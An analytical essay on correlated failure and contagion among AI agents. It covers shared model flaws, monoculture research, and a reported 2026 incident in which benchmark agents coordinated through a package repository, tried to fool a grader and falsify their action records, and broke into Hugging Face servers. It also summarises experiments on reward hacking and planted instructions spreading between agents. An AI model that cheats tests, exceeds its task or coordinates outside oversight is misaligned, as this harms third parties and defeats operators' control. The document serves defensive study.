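Spreading agents across many operators limits the damage from a break-in only if the other operators don't have the same weakness. In the earlier example of 1,000 separate agents, losses stayed near ten a year because the break-ins were independent. If break-ins are correlated, the same agents can go many years with few losses and then lose hundreds at once. How often that happens depends on how strongly failures at different sites are correlated.

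### Why adding agents stops helping

Let each of n agents fail in a given year with chance p, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the failures of any two agents. At ρ = 0, one agent's failure is no guide to another's. At ρ = 1, either both fail or neither does. The share of agents that fail in a year has the variance

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Each agent's outcome has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of n of these terms, plus a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of agents that fail.

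The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the share typically is from its average. With p at 1 per cent and 1,000 agents, the average is ten failures a year whatever the correlation. At ρ = 0 the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, or three agents, so most years have between four and sixteen failures. At ρ = 0.5 it is about 7 percentage points, or 70 agents. Since the average is only ten and the number can't fall below zero, most years must have few or no failures, and a small number of years must have very many.

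Adding agents shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/n but does not change ρ. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points for p = 1 per cent.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 7.0 |

If agents' failures have correlation ρ, the share of agents that fail varies at least as much as it would with 1/ρ independent agents, however many agents there are. That is two agents at ρ = 0.5 and a hundred at ρ = 0.01, so even a correlation that looks negligible cancels most of the benefit of having a million agents.

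*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to trading agents built on language models. In this setting, a failure is any part of an agent's trading that doesn't help return the market to the right price. Adding agents makes unrelated mistakes cancel out, but not shared ones, which push the price in the same direction.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how bad the worst year is. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. In half of all years they fail independently, and in the other half either all of them fail or none do. All 1,000 then fail together about once in 200 years. Or suppose agents fail only in about one year in fifty, when some event gives each of them an even chance of failing. Both cases have an average of ten failures a year and a correlation of about 0.5, but a hospital system would prepare differently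 for losing all its agents once in 200 years than for losing about half of them once in fifty.

### From Windows to hiring software

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate made up 94 per cent of the operating software sold to American consumers in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

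Geer and colleagues argue that spare copies protect against random faults, but that protecting against attacks on a shared flaw takes more than one kind of system. A hospital with a backup generator is safe from a random fault because the generator and the mains are unlikely to break on the same day. Spare computers with the same flaw don't help if an attack can reach them all.

The trade association that published their work had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the government's antitrust case, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes an early objection from a commentator, Gartenberg, who argued that hackers attack any popular system and would attack the alternatives to Windows if those became popular. He was probably right about which systems attract attackers, but his objection doesn't address the fact that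 an attacker facing two equally popular systems needs two exploits to reach everybody.

Geer and colleagues described harm from attacks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms hire one after the other, in random order, and each takes one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it makes the same mistakes for both firms. If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires the algorithm's top choice and the second has to settle for the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own recruiter instead, it gets an independent ranking and can often hire that recruiter's top choice.

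Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, a hiring algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two firms prefers it regardless of what the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if they both used recruiters.

The loss from shared errors may be small. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two firms use AI agents to screen job seekers, half of whom are highly productive. If one agent studies CVs and the other studies cover letters, 73 per cent of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69 per cent if both study the same documents. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a similar hiring market can lose and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave.

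A poor hire is a much milder failure than a stolen credential, so these results are little help in estimating how much damage an attack on a monoculture of agents could do. They are more useful for explaining why monocultures form. A firm that wants the best agent will pick the best model, and so will its competitors, even if they would all be safer using a mixture of models.

### What agents at separate sites have in common

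Salesforce, which stores customer records for many of the firms in the Drift case, also sells Agentforce, a product for building agents that work with those records. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw affecting every Agentforce agent that could have let an attacker extract sensitive customer data. The firms using Agentforce had different customers and no reason to think of themselves as connected. The Drift thief had to reach one supplier's store of tokens, but this flaw was present in each firm's own agents.

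Trout and colleagues don't report that anyone exploited it. They note that security researchers found most of the known flaws of this kind before criminals used them on a large scale. Attacks that would work on nearly all agents, regardless of developer, have so far been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

An unintentionally harmful change can also reach many users at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had become so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions.

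Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 80 per cent of business deployments. The formula also works with the average correlation across all pairs of agents, so this share can be used to estimate roughly how much dependence on a few providers could matter. Suppose that a flaw at a provider brings down every agent that uses it, that providers fail independently, and that nothing else goes wrong. Two agents then fail together whenever they share a provider. If the three providers split the 80 per cent equally, about 21 per cent of pairs share one (3 × 0.267²), and an unequal split raises that figure. With an average correlation of 0.21, a million agents are no steadier than about five independent ones.

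This probably overstates the effect of an outage, since one provider's models don't all fail together. Trout and colleagues add that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Backups help less against theft, because switching providers doesn't recover records an agent has already sent to a thief.

The calculation also leaves out everything else that agents share, such as cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 per cent of the cloud computing that agents run on, so agents with different model providers can still fail in the same cloud outage. The calculation assumes that a flaw in one company's model is absent from the others, which may be wrong.

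### Models from different developers

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. Applications in healthcare, finance and education depend on the same few models, mostly American and Chinese, so one fault can cause harm in several sectors at once. Repairing a model in use is hard because it disrupts everyone who depends on it.

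Bengio and colleagues add that models from different developers may share vulnerabilities, because separately built systems "seem to process information in similar ways". If so, a hospital and a bank that chose different suppliers for safety may still be vulnerable to the same attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests this might happen because developers train their models on much of the same data, some of which may come from other models.

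*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) is a mathematical study of several models that learn from the same data. A model can get a case wrong because of chance in its training, such as a random starting point, and retraining may fix the mistake. But if the data contain no examples of that kind of case, retraining doesn't help, and every model that learns from those data may make the same mistake.

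If one example in 1,000 shows a certain kind of attack, a set of 1,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing none (0.999^1,000), and a set of 3,000 has a 5 per cent chance. More data therefore closes such gaps quickly if the attack already exists somewhere in the world's text. A new kind of attack is missing from every developer's data at once. The theorems deal with simple yes-or-no classifiers, so they describe a mechanism but don't measure how strongly it affects large language models.

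*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five models by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed. For instance, if each model were wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five independent models would be wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. With less than half that improvement, the vote would be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

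*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Differences in provider and model design are therefore weak evidence that two models will fail independently.

The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind that agents use. If the trend has continued, firms that buy the most capable models are also buying the models whose errors are most alike.

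### The dispute over measurement

All these comparisons need a baseline estimate of how often models would fail together if their failures were unrelated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can determine the result.

Suppose that two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both should be wrong on about four questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). But if every model gets 60 easy questions right, and each model independently has an even chance on the other 40, each still gets about 80 right and both are wrong on about ten. A researcher who expected four shared mistakes would see strong signs of monoculture, even though the difficulty of the questions explains all ten.

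Jo and colleagues measured agreement between models on two large sets of test results. One covered 72 well-known models and about 14,000 questions, and the other covered 451 mostly open-weight models and about 12,000 harder questions. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement that earlier studies had found shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

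The next experiment by Jo and colleagues complicates this apparent refutation of the earlier findings. No one knows in advance how hard a question is for language models, so researchers infer it from how many models get it wrong. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because any question that all of those models missed counted as hard. When they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, the OpenAI models did show excess agreement. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when the sample includes no models from outside it.

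Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so analysts need to justify what their baseline allows for. For the 72 well-known models, they couldn't tell whether monoculture was absent or hidden. The 451 mostly open-weight models fell into two clusters, which matched the models' developers more closely than their strengths in different subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture is present.

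*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* had also examined difficulty, and found that models agreed only slightly more on harder questions. It claims that difficulty doesn't explain why agreement rises with capability. Jo and colleagues ask how much excess agreement there is, so both could be right.

The ten shared mistakes in the example affect whoever runs the agents, whatever the cause. The ρ in the variance formula is the correlation between failures, unadjusted for task difficulty, and is about 0.38 in the example. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Using a model with a different ancestry should help if the models fail together because they share an ancestry, but it won't help if they do so because some tasks are hard for every model.

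An average over test questions probably understates how many agents a deliberate attack can fool, because an attacker searches for the inputs that work on the most agents. The same average may overstate the danger from accidents, because agents at different firms seldom get the same hard task on the same day.

### Whether agents can choose to differ

How alike agents are may also depend on their goals. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others had a reason to match an unseen partner or to avoid matching one.

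| Agreement with the partner | Language models paired with copies of themselves | People |
|---|---|---|
| When matching was rewarded | 72% | 31% |
| When differing was rewarded | 27% | 4% |

The models could therefore make themselves less alike when they had a reason to, so a single fixed correlation is too simple to describe them. But they were much worse at it than people were. They often reasoned correctly in writing that they should pick something obscure, but copies of the same model then picked the same obscure thing. They did better when told to write a long list of answers and choose one at random. Pairs of different models also agreed less often than pairs of copies did.

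Whether separated agents fail independently matters when they have to react to the same event. If a cloud provider fails and thousands of agents each look for another supplier, they do best if they spread out across several. Copies of one model may all choose the same supplier and overload it.

The experiment is less relevant to break-ins, because agents can't choose to have different flaws the way they can choose different cities, particularly when nobody has discovered the flaws yet.

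### One flaw and one repair

When agents share a model, a developer that hosts it can also fix a flaw for all of them at once, which is an advantage over a mixture of models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a related point about hiring. When every firm uses the same algorithm, investigators can trace an unfair pattern of rejections to it and correct it, whereas the cause is harder to find when the pattern results from the combined rankings of many different algorithms. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of monoculture, so the two positions are presumably compatible.

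Suppose 1,000 agents run on one model that has one serious flaw a year, which its developer takes three days to fix. The agents are then exposed for 3,000 agent-days a year. If they are instead divided equally among ten models, each with one such flaw a year and a smaller security team that takes ten days to fix it, the total rises to 10,000 agent-days, but each flaw exposes at most 100 agents.

Whether the common model is better depends on what an attacker can do in three days. Trout and colleagues think fast repair is an underrated benefit of AI's rapid development, because companies rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives old flaws less time to cause losses. But thieves can copy a lot of data in three days, and a repair doesn't undo that. Nagaraj and Lee, the two Federal Reserve researchers, make the distinction between recoverable and irreversible losses central to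 their work. In their model, controls that detect or reverse harm work well on the first kind but do nothing about the second.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument is also about hiring, where nobody is hunting for a flaw to exploit against every firm in the same week.

### Whether the correlation is close to one

Nagaraj and Lee make the strongest claim about agents that share a base model, calling such agents' failures "near-comonotone". Comonotone losses rise and fall together, so the losses of identical agents would have a correlation close to one. Separating the agents would then give almost no protection against a flaw in the shared model.

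Nagaraj and Lee assume a degree of correlation between agents' failures and don't measure it, as with all their illustrative figures. In their simulation, an agent comes under attack when a hidden score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is shared by the whole fleet and the rest is specific to each session. They set the correlation between hidden scores at 0.55 and the chance of an attack at 3 per cent.

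Under those settings, attacks on different agents are much less closely linked than "near-comonotone" suggests. When one agent is under attack, a second agent is also under attack only about 23 per cent of the time, a correlation of about 0.2.

In the simulation, too, agents that share a base model are far from failing in lockstep. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the reserve each agent would need to cover its recoverable financial losses in all but the worst 1 per cent of cases. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 agents, each needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they share a base model. If the agents failed in lockstep, each would still need $2,245. Sharing a model therefore makes the reserve per agent about five times as large as in an independent fleet, but still about two-thirds smaller than a single agent's.

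The proof that a common model sets a lower limit on a fleet's worst losses doesn't need a correlation near one, just as any ρ above zero is enough to set a lower limit in the variance formula. How much an operator gains by separating agents depends on how high the limit on losses is, which is unknown. At ρ = 0.01, a thousand separated agents are about as steady as 91 independent ones, which is still a large improvement on a single pool that fails all at once. At ρ = 0.5, they are about as steady as two independent agents.

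To measure the correlation, researchers would need records of failures from many deployments that include the model, cloud and tools each one used. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks even what share of agents depends on the same three model providers. This lack of data is also a reason to treat the 80 per cent figure with caution.

Even complete records of what agents have in common might miss some of the correlation between their failures. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more when conditions are bad, their failures become correlated even when no two use the same model. Operators who choose different models and sites would still have this problem if their agents rely on one another's judgement.

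## How far trouble spreads among agents that share an environment

When agents rely on one another, the number that fail depends on how far a false belief, a planted instruction or a way of cheating spreads among them. Epidemiologists have a simple rule for when a disease keeps spreading, and it applies to agents with some adjustments.

### When spread sustains itself

Suppose that an agent with a bad habit meets m others and converts each of them with chance p. It then converts p × m others on average, a figure known as the reproduction number, R. If R is above 1, each generation of converts tends to be larger than the last. Spread therefore sustains itself when

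m > 1/p

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold for ideas that pass from agent to agent. An idea keeps spreading only if each converted agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that a meeting converts the other agent. If p is 0.16, each converted agent has to meet more than about six others.

With five contacts, R is 0.8, and one converted agent leads to about five converted agents in total, including itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). With ten contacts, R is 1.6, and the habit can keep spreading until few unconverted agents remain, but it still dies out by chance about 31 per cent of the time, usually because the first agent converts nobody. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) shows a similar pattern in simulated networks of agents. In one set of runs, increasing the number of contacts from 16 to 30 raised R from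 0.64 to 1.2, but the chance of an outbreak rose only from about 5 to 20 per cent.

*Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (2026) gives the standard formula for diseases, which also includes how long each case stays infectious. An operator can therefore slow spread by reducing contacts between agents, making agents harder to convert, or catching converted agents sooner.

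*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that contagion needs both a usable path and a recipient that adopts the bad behaviour, and that the path can be a direct message, a shared network or a stored file. The indirect paths make contacts between agents harder to count than they seem.

A single value of p can also mislead. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), beliefs spread among agents by complex contagion, in which several sources together persuade far more than one does. An operator who measured p with one sender would therefore underestimate the spread. In the same experiments, dislodging an established belief was harder than preventing it.

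### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, the three researchers examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

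OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way, which means many agents had impossible tasks. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, intending to isolate them from one another.

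But all the agents installed software from one internal package repository, where users could see one another's activity. Agents with impossible tasks searched the repository for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents. Late on 8 July, one of them started leaving messages there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

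Earlier agents had already left one another messages in the same repository in June, and on 4 July heavy agent traffic caused an outage. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased the messages. New agents had a message board running again about a day after the tests resumed.

Within hours, agents on the new board had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly believed that a grader would check how each agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of them therefore spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running, including by trying to falsify records of their own actions.

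This search led to the attack, because agents were looking for clues about the grader on Hugging Face's servers. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. By the afternoon, agents were running their own code on the servers, and they then reached private databases.

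About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 per cent soon joined. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What sharing added

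The repository meant that one post could reach every agent on the board, when the agents would otherwise have had almost no contact with one another. If 1,000 agents read each post, an idea can keep spreading even if only slightly more than one in a thousand readers repeat it.

The board also let agents build on one another's discoveries. One agent found how to read Hugging Face's files, and another found how to run code. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. For example, an agent could arrange for a message to reach the board when the grader ran, but by then the agent would have stopped, so only other agents could learn from the result.

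The agents organised themselves to some extent. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

It is unclear how much this organisation helped. The agents found no general way past the grader during the period studied, and some of the coordination may only have distracted them. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents did with the same amount of model output. Anderson thinks real attacks gain more from coordination, because agents can combine partial discoveries and act before defenders respond.

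It is also unclear how far the board changed the agents' behaviour. Most agents found it while already looking for a way to cheat, so it may largely have gathered agents that were inclined to misbehave. Even if OpenAI ran only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of them. Because this group was self-selected, the share that joined the attack, 90 per cent, can't be generalised to other agents.

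Still, self-selection doesn't fully explain why hundreds of agents with different tasks turned to the same target within hours. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few held back. An AI-assisted review of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period found that 97 hoped to learn about the grader. In 25 cases another agent had assigned or divided up the work, and 21 agents mentioned helping their peers. Some agents may also have joined without being influenced by others, since agents built on the same model might react alike to the same news.

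### Limits of the evidence

Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents in this incident therefore faced unusually few obstacles. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's usual filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. Agents without that training might have ignored the board.

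OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It excluded how well its safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in, the planned repairs, and events after 13 July, when, by OpenAI's account, agents got further into the company's own infrastructure. The transcripts covered only agents that had used the board, so the investigators could not compare those agents with similar ones that never found it.

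Three people had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the account of why agents joined.

### Whether agents can turn together

Many arguments that AI systems are safe rest on evidence that current models don't pursue a hidden goal consistently across situations. Drawing on the incident, Anderson warns that a large group of agents could still go wrong at the same time if something in their surroundings changed how they behaved, which he calls a "sudden turn".

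He describes two ways it could happen. A bad idea could pass from agent to agent, as on the message board, or many agents could read the same harmful text and react to it in the same way. That text could be, for instance, in the code base that all of an AI company's agents work on. The second way resembles a shared vulnerability, so cutting the links between agents would not prevent it.

A monitor built on the same model might turn along with the agents it watches, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family. He thinks AI companies underestimate the danger of sudden turns, though he considers them less dangerous than agents plotting together in advance.

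He also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strong this kind of spread is. The agents on the message board were already misbehaving, and their peers' example may only have given them an excuse to continue. One reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". In a second incident, during tests by AISI, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, which suggests that agents don't need a private channel.

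### Whether exposure changes behaviour

Experiments can separate influence from self-selection, because the researcher decides which agents see the bad example. Papadopoulos and colleagues put six agents to work on a coding project in one sandbox, where they shared files and could message one another. One agent had instructions to spread an ideology. Some ideologies were mild, such as devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should rule humans.

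The experiment used two layouts. In one, the first agent could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one, which could message the rest. An agent counted as converted only if it clearly argued for the ideology in its memory file at the end.

Mild ideologies spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief in AI rule spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When all communication had to pass through a go-between, few agents beyond it converted. However, the ideologies had evolved in the open layout, so one adapted to the narrower layout might have spread further.

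A second set-up tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and afterwards retained only what they had saved in their files. Agents that had stored the message among their standing instructions passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for those that had stored it elsewhere. The threshold formula implies that the message can keep spreading if each agent has at least about two contacts in the first case, or about six in the second. These rates are probably near the top of the range, because the researchers had refined the messages over many rounds to make them spread.

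Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a behaviour closer to the one on OpenAI's message board. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed, and instructed the agents not to work around the test and to report it if they could not finish.

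When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on one of the two problems grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted agent began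 cheating to 30 per cent three rounds later.

The planted cheat can't have caused all of this. In that first round, 11 per cent of 191 is about 21 agents per network, but at most six could have seen the planted agent's code. Others may have cheated because they saw teammates fail and concluded that the test couldn't be passed honestly, much as OpenAI's agents looked for shortcuts when their tasks were impossible. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, whereas none did when the record was empty.

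The 44 and 2 per cent figures therefore probably reflect other influences as well as copying. The team experiments are stronger evidence that exposure itself matters, because in several of them agents saw the same record with only one detail changed.

The spread also depended on the task and the model. On the other programming problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, although a planted agent cheated there too. All the network agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. In a smaller experiment, Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

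### Whether position in the network matters

An agent's position in a network may affect how much it influences other agents and how likely it is to be converted. Experiments so far support the effect on influence better than the effect on conversion.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a naming game. In each round, two linked agents each choose one of two words and score a point if they match. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. After everyone had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some agents with stubborn ones that always used the other word. They looked for the smallest stubborn minority that would switch the whole population to its word at least half the time.

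The result depended on where the stubborn agents were. In the most uneven network, a few hubs had up to 100 links, while about half the agents had four or five.

| Where the stubborn agents were | Median share needed | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the hubs | 3% | about 260 |
| At random | 16% | 1,600 |
| At the agents with the fewest links | 35% | about 3,490 |

In a more even network, the medians were closer together, at about 6, 13 and 15 per cent. An attacker with limited resources would therefore do best to target the hubs, and would gain most from doing so where links are most uneven. For most of the models, networks with limited links were also easier to tip than a population in which any agent could meet any other, so removing links at random may make a group easier to tip.

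The game is very different from a cyberattack. Neither word is right or wrong, and agents gain by agreeing, so they lose little by switching once enough of their neighbours have switched. An agent that joins an attack, by contrast, has to break its instructions. The simulation also used behaviour patterns extracted from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, rather than running the models themselves. The ranking of positions is more likely than the percentages to carry over to working agents.

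*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examined how agents' positions affected whether they were converted. The assistants in the study worked for different people, had private memories and could not message one another. They were connected only through the files their users exchanged. The researchers planted harmful instructions in three files and watched 30 assistants work through about 190 tasks. They ran this test 12 times, with four models in three simulated communities.

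The instructions reached between 60 and 100 per cent of the assistants, depending on the model and the community. Assistants converted early on each converted an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, R, was above 1 for every model at first, then fell below 1 as fewer unconverted assistants remained.

Assistants whose files had many readers tended to adopt the instructions earlier, mostly because they had earlier and more frequent turns and so met them sooner. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93 per cent of the well-connected ones eventually adopted the instructions, compared with 92 per cent of the others, so an assistant's position made almost no difference to whether it adopted them.

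This is consistent with the findings of Passaro and colleagues, who varied where the influence came from. Senders also mattered a great deal in the file experiment. More than half of the converted assistants converted nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. One file directly converted 14 assistants over 41 time steps. An operator who can inspect only some files should therefore start with the most widely read, but shouldn't assume that an assistant at the edge of the network is safe.

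### How easily the spread stops

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the most effective remedy was a short paragraph in agents' instructions warning about ideas that promote their own spread. It made the agents almost completely immune. The protection held when the researchers tried to evolve new messages to overcome it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded converted ones to remove the message.

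The warning can stop sustained spread without reaching every agent. If each converted agent would otherwise convert R others, it is enough to warn a random share of 1 − 1/R of the agents. With ten contacts and a 55 per cent chance of conversion, R is 5.5 and the share is 82 per cent. With a 16 per cent chance, R is 1.6 and the share is 38 per cent. This assumes that the warning works perfectly and that agents mix evenly. If a group of unwarned agents mostly talk to one another, conversion could still spread within that group.

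The message also spread less when agents had a task to do, because they often forgot to pass it on. On a simulated social network, where agents trusted one another less and unrelated posts distracted them, the researchers could not get an ordinary message to spread. They found several attempts to spread such messages on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any was very successful.

Cheating was harder to stop than ideology. Vaid tested several measures, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

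| Measure | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One warning from an honest teammate | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings throughout a network of 256 | 30% | 12% |
| A notice that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance | 96% | 68% |

Far fewer agents cheated when they were warned before the system had marked the cheat as accepted (20 per cent) than when they were warned afterwards (82 per cent). An ideology may be easier to stop than a cheat because it brings an agent no benefit, whereas a cheat offers a way to pass a test that the agent can't pass honestly.

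Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. Starting new sessions may therefore remove much of the habit of cheating, as long as the new agent can't see the old work.

Resetting agents is less effective when the trouble is in their files. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant with a cleared memory could pick up the instructions again from the next infected file, and one line of infections resumed after a pause of 23 time steps. A classifier that screened new memories caught every infected one, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that looked like instructions. Operators could also block the main version of the attack by limiting which outside services assistants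 may contact.

This kind of attack takes some effort to develop. The researchers needed 4,002 trial runs to find instructions that spread among assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, but they don't take this as evidence that it is immune.

None of the four experiments tested the newest generation of models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Vaid's experiments and *Share-Borne AI Virus* came closest, using GPT-5.6 Luna, and both found substantial spread. *Mind Viruses* found near-total immunity in older models, so an operator should retest the warning before relying on it.

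Newer models won't necessarily be more resistant. In the experiments with pairs of agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4, also a strong model at the time, was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. How a developer trains a model may matter more than the model's general ability.

### What would show that isolation works

A bad idea may fail to spread because the agents are well isolated, because they resisted it, or because they were lucky. Agents that merely resisted one idea may accept the next, but if there is no path between them, neither idea can spread.

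To test isolation separately from the agents' own resistance, an operator could instruct every agent to look for other agents and repeat any marked phrase it found. The operator would then give one agent a harmless marked phrase. If the phrase appeared in another sandbox, there would be a path between the two sandboxes. Checking only the intended links would miss paths like OpenAI's package repository, which was not meant to carry messages.

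The test also has to include many agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a way to open a channel. A test with 100 agents would miss the problem 99 per cent of the time, but in a run of 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one would find a way is 86 per cent. Other agents could then use the channel without discovering it themselves.

To measure what sharing adds, an operator could give the same tasks to two randomly chosen groups of agents, one with a common repository and the other with a separate copy for each agent. If both groups cheated equally often, the shared repository would have contributed little. If the group with the common repository cheated much more often, that would be much stronger evidence of contagion than the Hugging Face incident, where agents selected themselves.

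The test should also continue after a clean-up. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that correct themselves from agents that an operator has quarantined or reset. A reset can end an outbreak without making the next one less likely. For example, OpenAI's new repository started with no messages, but agents could still see one another's activity there, and they soon had another message board.

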